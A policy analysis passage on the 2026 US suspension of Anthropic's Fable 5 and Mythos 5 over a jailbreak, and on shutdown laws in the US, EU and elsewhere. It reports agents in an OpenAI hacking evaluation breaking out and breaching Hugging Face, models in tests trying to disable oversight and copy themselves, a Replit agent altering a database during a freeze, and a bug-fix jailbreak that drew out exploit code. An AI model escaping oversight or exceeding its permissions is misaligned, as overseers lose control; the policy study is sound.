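The government's stated concern was a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. White House adviser David Sacks gave the fullest official account, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces in part. Sacks said a partner both sides trusted had found a bypass that exposed Mythos's hacking abilities, and the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, Amodei refused, and the administration issued the order "reluctantly".

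Other officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude. According to Nolan, they told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of requests. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing it as an isolated case.

The White House may have had a second concern. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. It is unclear which group this was, how it gained access or how the White House found out. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the bypass. The suspicion would at least explain why the letter also covered Mythos 5, which went to selected partners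 without many of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed.

Anthropic responded that the bypass was narrow. The letter gave no details and the government had presented its evidence only verbally, but the company obtained a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The company said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The model had found a few minor vulnerabilities and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested eight other models on that exploit, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. They included Anthropic's own cheapest model (Haiku 4.5), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

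Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask. This supports Anthropic's account but is not independent evidence, because Anthropic gave her the report and ran the comparison itself. The government has not published evidence that would let anyone check either account.

The comparison also does not fully answer the government's worry. It does not show what Fable 5 might have done with a harder target once its safeguards had failed, only that this result was available elsewhere. Amazon's researchers had got past part of the protection within about two days of the launch. Anthropic replies that it deliberately blocks many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass let through only requests in that margin. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards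 and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought fairly highly of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate.

Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to act on the bypass, and that Anthropic resisted because it thought the danger was small. They disagreed about how serious the danger was, and no agreed scale existed to settle the question.

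Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. In an essay two days before the letter, Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models by outside experts, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Rozenshtein quotes Amodei's support in the same essay for a power to block models that present unacceptable risks. On 12 June Anthropic repeated this position, but said the process should be set by statute and be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because no company can yet prevent every such jailbreak.

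Critics faulted both Anthropic and the government. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Others suspected that the order was revenge. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. Sacks denied any connection. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in late June at the government's request, which is some evidence for Sacks's account. But that was a request made before a general launch, whereas Anthropic was given an order after its models had launched.

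### What happened to customers

Customers had no advance notice, whereas they get at least 60 days' notice of a planned retirement. On its status page, Anthropic classed the suspension as "minor" and explained it only by linking to the company's statement. Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?*, an independent record of outages, lists the suspension as the longest incident in a year, at 19 days.

Anthropic's other models kept working, but customers' software did not always switch to them. A comment on simonw, Willison's newsletter, quotes an on-screen message telling users that Fable 5 was unavailable and to choose Opus instead. At the software-tools company GitLab, the Duo assistant began producing errors because its servers still offered Fable 5 after it had stopped working. Engineers removed Fable 5 from the service, but users still had to select another model by hand, according to GitLab's incident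 record, *Duo* (2026). Users of the coding program Cursor posted long error logs in a thread on the company's forum, *Fable 5 Model Not Available*, and learned the reason from a reply.

News also took time to travel down the chain of suppliers. At 08:25 UTC on 13 June, more than seven and a half hours after Anthropic's notice, the web-hosting company Netlify posted a notice that requests to Fable 5 were failing. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that Netlify marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, but Fable 5 did not return for more than two weeks after that. An automated system set to retry Fable 5 once the incident was marked "resolved" would have failed again immediately.

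Anthropic's status page reported elevated errors on Opus 4.8, the fallback model, 73 minutes after the company announced the suspension, according to IsDown (2026). A sudden move of Fable users to Opus could have caused the errors, but the page lists no cause. Other Claude models had similar trouble in the days before, so the timing might be a coincidence.

Anthropic did not mention agents that were partway through a task in either of its two statements. According to its documentation, when a response breaks off after the model has finished a tool call, Claude Code keeps the completed part, runs that call and continues from the result. Versions before 2.1.199 discarded the partial output instead. With the newer behavior, an agent using Fable 5 would presumably have failed at its next request, after completing its last action but before starting the rest of the job. Recovering such a task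 safely depends on the logs and keys described earlier, and the shutdown gave customers no time to add them.

Legion LegalTech made the most detailed first-hand complaint. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order would have barred them even if Anthropic had been able to check which users it covered. In its court filing, quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion said that it "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously" and called the harm "existential". Legion was asking for an injunction, so it had reason to describe its losses in strong terms. It could still use Opus 4.8, and it had managed without Fable 5 until 9 June.

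Nolan reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were using Fable 5 when it was switched off, but the report does not name a hospital or describe any harm to patients. The claim about hospitals also needs caution because the model had been out for only three days, which is very little time to build it into clinical work. The same order six months after launch could have done much more damage.

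Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for every tool that might call the two models, including through aliases and fallback settings. Companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model were particularly exposed, since they could have moved to Fable 5 without anyone choosing it. The firm also warned that switching to another model might require rechecking customer contracts, data rules and testing requirements. A bank or clinic may therefore be unable to use a fallback model immediately, even if it works technically.

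Politicians abroad treated the shutdown as a warning about dependence on American companies. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls the infrastructure can unplug it. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. These reactions show harm that Commerce could not reverse by lifting the order, but not how many customers left.

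### How the models came back

Mythos 5, the less protected model, returned first. On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of American companies and federal agencies to use it. The list had more than 100 members, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), and Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time. Fable 5 stayed off because it had too many users to vet.

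For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier with help from the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which is hard to avoid because the bypass consists largely of asking for bug fixes.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. It told Anthropic by letter that the models no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) adds that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or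 circumstances changed. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July. The day before, it had said only that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry would follow as quickly as possible.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, because it seems to have needed little more than a plain request. Officials and companies could still disagree about a score, but they would be using the same criteria.

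### Whether a narrower measure would have worked

Maldonado argues that the government should have started with less drastic measures, and proposes three: time to repair the flaw, a restriction on only the dangerous capability, and tiered access to the most powerful models. Whether these would have been enough depends on which of the two security concerns mattered more.

**Time to patch** would follow the normal practice for software flaws. The government would disclose the jailbreak in confidence, set a deadline, check the repair, and escalate only if it failed. According to Sacks, officials tried an informal version of this and Amodei refused. But they allowed less than a day between Amazon's call and the order, and Anthropic said it had received no written details. A written demand with the report attached and a deadline of a few days would have tested whether Anthropic was really unwilling.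 The flaw would stay open in the meantime, which is tolerable if weaker models can do what the jailbreak makes possible, but much less so if a hostile group is already using it.

**Restricting one capability** could have covered that gap. Anthropic could have temporarily sent every request involving code to Opus 4.8 and kept Fable 5 for everything else. This would have frustrated programmers, and the filter would have missed some requests. A more selective filter would have been less disruptive, but it needed a classifier that Anthropic had not yet trained. For the bypass Amazon reported, redirecting all code requests looks like the best of the three options, because it addresses the stated danger and leaves most other uses unaffected.

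It would have done little about suspected Chinese access, because someone who wants to distil a model can learn from its answers on any subject. The natural first step against that access would have been to find and block the accounts involved. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate misuse, but it could not search for a group that nobody had told it about.

**Tiered access** addresses both concerns because it admits only vetted organisations. Maldonado takes the return of Mythos 5 to about 100 institutions as proof that narrower options existed. That is persuasive for Mythos 5, though it is unclear what the order achieved, since Anthropic had already limited that model to selected partners before the government stepped in. It is less persuasive for Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Restricting it to 100 organisations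 would have amounted to a shutdown for nearly all of its users.

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* goes further than Maldonado and argues that the shutdown did not improve safety at all, which is probably too strong. If the suspicion about the China-linked group was correct, turning off both models ended the group's access, at least through Anthropic's servers. The critics have the better case if the bypass was the only real problem, since Anthropic's eight comparison models stayed available throughout.

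Maldonado would also require the government to show, before restricting a model, that the dangerous ability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems. This requirement would have made officials test Anthropic's central claim before acting on 12 June instead of during the following two weeks. In a real emergency the test could take too long, so a short order that expires unless the government produces its evidence might work better. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government statutory power to order models stopped.

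## The AI Kill Switch Act and US state laws

On 23 July 2026, about three weeks after Commerce lifted its controls on Fable 5, Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). The bill would require large AI companies to keep a working means of stopping their models. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency.

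### Who and what the bill covers

An AI system falls under the bill if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company falls under it if it meets three conditions:

- It runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to others, for example through an API or a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it had gross revenue of at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

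The bill covers products that incorporate a model, so it could apply to a cloud host or a large deployer as well as the developer. That would help with a model that runs on several clouds. The California and New York laws apply only to developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The revenue condition could be read as applying to each model separately or to all of a company's large models together. Under the first reading, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, because the model came out that June and earned nothing in 2025. Under the second, Anthropic would presumably have qualified. The department could settle this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

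The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. When it updates the definitions, the department would have to consider how developers release their weights, but the bill contains no remedy for weights already published.

### The controls a company must keep

Within the same 90 days, the department would have to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The company could suspend an account if the company or the department believed its use risked causing a serious incident or breaking the law or the terms of service.

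The bill also lists graduated measures like those O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023. They include slowing inference, disabling one capability, and moving operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. But the department only has to consider requiring these measures, so the final rules could require only the four basic controls.

The bill does not limit how long a stop may take or require companies to practise one. OpenAI needed ten days in July to stop the last known copy of its research model, and the bill's text would not clearly have prohibited that delay. The department would also publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, due 180 days after enactment, three months after the rules are due.

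### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a *covered incident* had occurred. The bill lists four kinds, and all of them must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
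- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill sets a minimum amount of harm only for unintended conduct. Its examples of loss of control include disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context", changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining access to the system's own weights. An agent that changes a live database during a freeze, as Replit's did, has disobeyed its operator, but a small company's only customer database may or may not count as a high-stakes context. The sabotage provision doesn't specify who the saboteur is, so an employee who blocked a shutdown could trigger it too.

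Definitions this broad could cover many incidents. Suppose a company's customers run 10 million agent sessions a day, and an agent hides something from a monitor in one out of every 10 million sessions. The company would average one covered incident a day. It would have to report each one within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and each would give the Secretary grounds for an order.

In another respect the power is narrow, because an order can be issued only after the incident has happened. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, described it as letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only as the trigger for the graduated measures that the department might require companies to maintain.

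### What happens after an order

Before making that determination, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The order could include any of the four basic controls and would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

The company would then have to do three things as soon as practicable:

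1. Preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the automatic records of how it has been running.
2. Notify operators and users, as far as practicable, of the order and how it might affect them.
3. Confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.

The department would check compliance through an audit, telemetry or an inspection, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

The company would have 48 hours from receiving the order to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the department did not decide on the petition within five days, it would count as denied, so the process could take up to a week. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order within 60 days of receiving it.

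Preserving the records would help investigators, who in July had to work from transcripts because OpenAI had locked the research model away. But the duty to preserve them falls only on the company that receives the order, and a deployer often runs the harness and keeps the log of what an agent was doing. The bill has no rule for agents that are partway through a task. The duty to notify users begins with the order, so the notice could arrive after the model has stopped. The order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for restarting the model.

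The bill sets penalties of up to $2 million a day for violating its general requirements and up to $20 million a day for violating its requirements on emergency orders, both after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would make more than $20 million a day from it, so the fine alone might not make the company comply. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would probably be more effective. Companies would have 30 days to correct trivial violations and technical defects without penalty.

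### Whether the bill would have covered the two events of 2026

The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as addressing both the Hugging Face breach and the problems with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. However, each event may fall outside the bill's definitions.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's internal hacking evaluation, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI never offered to customers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that both facts make it difficult to apply the bill, which excludes incidents in structured testing and covers companies that make a system available to third parties.

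One could reasonably argue that the testing exclusion does not apply. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had left it and broken into another company's servers. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies to everything that resulted from the evaluation.

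It is harder to say whether the Act would have covered the research model, which was unreleased and used for most of the attack. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold. If the testing exclusion did not apply, the Secretary might have been able to stop Sol for every customer without having clear power over the research model. An amendment could fix this by covering internal use and ending the exclusion as soon as a test affects an outsider's system.

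Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the public evidence showed no serious harm. Nobody had interfered with a shutdown, and nobody reported that the model had hidden anything from a monitor. The researchers bypassed the safeguards largely by asking the model to fix code, so the model was doing what its user wanted. A government lawyer could argue that the model was pursuing an unintended goal because Anthropic, its developer, had not intended it to help with exploits. That argument would stretch "loss of control" to include almost every successful jailbreak. Anthropic could also reply that Amazon's research was itself structured testing.

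The suspected use of Mythos by a China-linked group fits no better, because it would be misuse by people. Anthropic would have needed the ability to suspend the group's accounts. The bill lets the department identify accounts that pose a risk, but does not clearly let it order a suspension before a covered incident.

CISA could not close these gaps by redefining an incident, because the bill as introduced lets it update only the definitions of covered companies and systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports instead that the agency would decide which security incidents count.

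### The arguments for and against

Supporters first point out that companies are not required to be able to stop their models. Lieu's office calls the use of export law against Fable 5 awkward, and Lieu wants the government to have a clear authority and process instead. That answers a fair criticism of the June order. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's objection that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

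Another supporter, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, pointed to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Those tests are a good reason to put an off-switch where the model cannot reach it, though the bill does not specifically require this. The announcement also cites polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, though voters who want companies to have one may not want a cabinet secretary to control it.

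The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that a mandatory off-switch would be a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers would look for. The Clipper Chip was an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed government access, and researchers found a serious flaw in it the next year. The article acknowledges that the chip threatened the secrecy of messages, whereas an off-switch threatens the availability of a service.

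The comparison is weaker than that concession suggests. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary would send an order and the company would carry it out, using controls that a hosted service largely has already, so the government would not have a switch of its own. Companies would still need to protect a fast, central off-switch very well, because an attacker who took it over could cut off every customer at once.

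The article also warns about banks, power grids and water systems that come to depend on AI agents. The bill gives them limited protection, because the department must consider the danger to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules but need not when it issues an order. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but this requirement does not take into account the harm done by stopping the model. If 200 hospitals used a model to schedule staff and the Secretary wrongly ended all inference, the hospitals would lose the service immediately, and the company's petition would not restore it.

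Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate over kill switches shows how little some participants understand the technology. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that systems are "not yet at the point" of seizing computers and resisting shutdown. He would require monitoring instead. The July breach partly supports this view, because OpenAI's staff had investigated an alert about the hacking evaluation two weeks earlier and let the run continue. But the breach also showed that agents could take over a cluster of computers, and that finding every copy of a model takes time even when its owner wants to stop it.

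Klaassen and Frazier (2026) raise a more basic objection in the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* They argue that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 specifies who decides, but it leaves the choice of what to shut off largely to the Secretary, and its definitions make it hard to predict when a shutdown would be justified.

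That combination leaves room for political misuse. The Secretary and the two officials the Secretary consults are all presidential appointees. Companies have some reason to worry, because some observers saw the June order as revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The definitions are so broad that an official who wanted to punish a company could use a real but minor incident to do it.

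Proportionality and court review would limit such an order. But the company must first appeal to the Secretary who issued the order, and the bill sets no deadline for the court. The bill also doesn't require the Secretary to publish the order or explain it to the company. Having the order expire after a short time would probably be the simplest protection, because the Secretary would have to justify it again to keep the model off.

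CyberScoop's article adds that foreign governments may not want American agents that Washington can switch off. The Fable 5 order had already raised that fear. Published triggers might reassure some governments, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to consult allies or consider users abroad.

### From California's SB 1047 to the laws in force

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" in place before training began. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to consider the danger that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers who were training or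 running such models.

Under California's SB 1047, the developer would have held the kill switch, and the state's attorney general would have had to go to court. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* therefore overstates the case when it calls the bill the most direct attempt to legislate "government-accessible kill switches". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by whether people used them in risky settings. CyberScoop's article criticizes H.R. 9917's thresholds on much the same grounds.

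The state laws that followed rely on disclosure, and none of them requires an off-switch or lets an official order a stop.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Incident reporting required |

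The California deadlines come from a summary on the legal site JD Supra, and the New York and Illinois dates come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws could still indirectly affect how a company stops a model. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that promised to withdraw a dangerous model within a day would have to do so or risk a fine. Existing frameworks rarely include such specific promises. An audit could at least reveal that a promised procedure does not exist.

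Incident reporting rules would probably not have led to an earlier stop in July. OpenAI connected the alert with its evaluation on 19 July and disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July, within even New York's 72-hour deadline. California's law might not have required a loss-of-control report at all, because it covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

### The rival FRONTIER Act

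Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a broader bill on the same day that Lieu and Moran introduced theirs. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require safety frameworks, audits and incident reports from large developers, and includes its own power to stop a model. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

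| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
| Models used only inside a company | Probably outside the bill | Included |
| Warning before the order | Not required | Required, with a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent |
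| How long the order lasts | No limit | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| When a court can review it | At once | Generally only after the first order has become final |
| Highest fine per day | $20 million | $10 million |

A *catastrophic risk* here means a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control. A company could get a hearing within 30 days of applying for one, and the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The Secretary would also have to state the conditions for lifting the order and lift it once the company met them.

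FRONTIER would have suited the July breach better in some ways. It covers internal use, and its orders extend by default to modified versions of a model, which OpenAI took several more days to stop. But to issue an order, Commerce would have had to show a danger of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The company's duty to report begins much earlier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that most of the bill's reporting triggers require no harm, so a model's escape from its testing sandbox may count.

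Under FRONTIER, the outcome for Fable 5 might have depended on Anthropic's comparison with other models. FRONTIER counts help with a cyberweapon only if that help "is not publicly available", and Anthropic could have pointed to the eight models that reproduced the exploit. Commerce would normally have had to give the company notice and time to fix the problem, the lack of which was one of the main complaints about the June order. FRONTIER's time limit would have made no difference, because the June controls lasted only 18 days.

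The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says FRONTIER's emergency orders would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not then use an export-control letter for that purpose, though it might still send one citing a different danger. H.R. 9917 leaves the export-control route open. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, it would have to clarify whether Homeland Security's orders were still allowed.

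The two bills' sponsors also disagree about whether federal law should override state law. As introduced, FRONTIER would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk, and Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. FRONTIER's sponsors argue in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that one national standard would spare developers from complying with differing state rules. Lieu accepts that federal rules could replace weaker state ones but opposes preventing states from setting stricter ones. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would keep the more protective state laws, but no new bill text had followed by late November.

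### Where the bills stand

In late November H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the *lame duck* session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed FRONTIER as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

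Support from both parties has not been enough so far. Giella reports that in September the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, a Republican senator's bill. It would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut their systems down. Lieu's position will be stronger in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers and he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-highest House post. President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

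## Powers to stop AI systems in the European Union, Britain and China

The European Union already has a legal power similar to the one the AI Kill Switch Act would create. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, be able to interrupt it. Article 93 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, have a model withdrawn from the European market.

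The Commission has held its powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 14 does not apply yet, because a July 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. Under the text published by EUR-Lex, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, such as medical devices.

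### What a "safe state" means for an agent

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to give overseers a stop button, or something similar, that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act also requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and that duty has the same postponed dates.

Many agents will fall outside these rules. A coding agent like Replit's is not high-risk merely because it can delete a database. A system already in use before the rules apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

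Article 14 does not define a safe state. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an information site, points out that halting in a safe state is a different engineering problem from stopping execution. Engineers have dealt with the same problem in factory machinery. The international standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes cutting the power at once from a controlled stop, in which the machine keeps its power until it has stopped moving. For an agent, the rough equivalents are *immediate halt* and *drain*.

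Suppose an agent is screening 400 job applicants and has emailed 150 rejections when a recruiter presses stop. If the button only ends the program, a scheduled job may still send the remaining emails at midnight. A safe stop would also have to cancel that job, check whether the 151st email went out and save a list of everyone contacted.

The 150 rejections would still stand, and some may be wrong. Article 14 lists the ability to reverse a system's output separately from the ability to stop it, so a halt could arguably count as safe even if earlier rejections were wrong. But the article's purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which supports a stricter reading in which the recruiter must at least be able to find the people affected.

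The safe state also depends on the agent's job. For an agent adjusting the pressure in a water network, it may mean handing control to a person with the pumps still running. A useful definition of a safe state for agents would probably require that no new action can start, that someone has taken over anything that must continue, and that the system lists every action whose outcome is unknown.

AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14, but it does not bind other countries. The amended Act includes Articles 8 to 15 among the subjects for Commission guidelines, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard that covers human oversight. Either the Commission guidelines or the standard would be a better place for a common definition.

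### What the Commission can require

*Article 93* lets the European Commission "request" that a provider take steps to comply with certain duties, take steps to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a risk at EU level. Restriction, withdrawal and recall need only meet the general test of being "necessary and appropriate". It seems odd that the more drastic measures have the looser condition, and a court might well apply the stricter one to them too.

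The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, withdrawal prevents a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, while recall includes disabling a system that deployers already have. If applied to models, withdrawal might stop new sales but leave existing customers connected. But a company that hosts its model supplies it again with every request, so the distinction between withdrawal and recall may not hold. An order would need to specify whose use of the model must end.

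A provider could probably comply by blocking users located in the EU. Blocking by location is much easier than checking nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June. The block would still be imperfect, since a European company's agent may run on American servers.

Article 93 sets no expiry date for a stop and has no rule for tasks in progress. The Commission's AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter without a stop.

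The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office power over most systems that a company builds on its own model, which presumably include ChatGPT and Claude Code. The office can prohibit or recall such a system after notifying the national authorities concerned. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with $7.3 billion in annual revenue, that would be about $1 million a day, compared with a maximum of $20 million under the AI Kill Switch Act.

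### Reporting a serious incident

The Commission may first learn of a danger from the company itself. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way.

The deadline for a first report depends on the harm. It is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares the code with Chinese rules. The longest deadline is 15 days. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's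 *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the model's part in it, the root cause and any corrective action.

An incident does not automatically require a pause. Under a separate commitment, a company that finds its model's risks unacceptable must act, if necessary by withdrawing or recalling the model. The company makes that judgement itself, and the code does not specify how many hours it has to withdraw the model.

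### How fast an order could come

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out much of the procedure. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a passage explaining that model providers also have the hearing rights in EU product law. Those rights come from *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), which gives a company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

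| Route | What the Commission needs | Time for the company to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request under Article 93 | A measure that is necessary and appropriate | At least 10 working days beforehand |
| Urgent request under Article 93 | The same, and urgency that rules out a hearing first | None beforehand, but a hearing as soon as possible afterwards |
| Interim decision | An urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act | No minimum in the regulation |
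| Fine | A breach, or failure to carry out a requested measure | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings |

If the Commission had held these powers in June and had given Anthropic notice on Friday 12 June, the day of the Commerce Department's letter, the ten working days would have run from Monday 15 June to Friday 26 June. The Commission could not have requested a withdrawal until Monday 29 June, the day before Commerce lifted its controls.

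The Commission could make an interim decision much sooner, perhaps on the same day if officials already had the evidence. The decision can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open. But the Commission must find an apparent breach of the Act, so it would have difficulty using this power against a dangerous model whose provider seems to have followed every rule.

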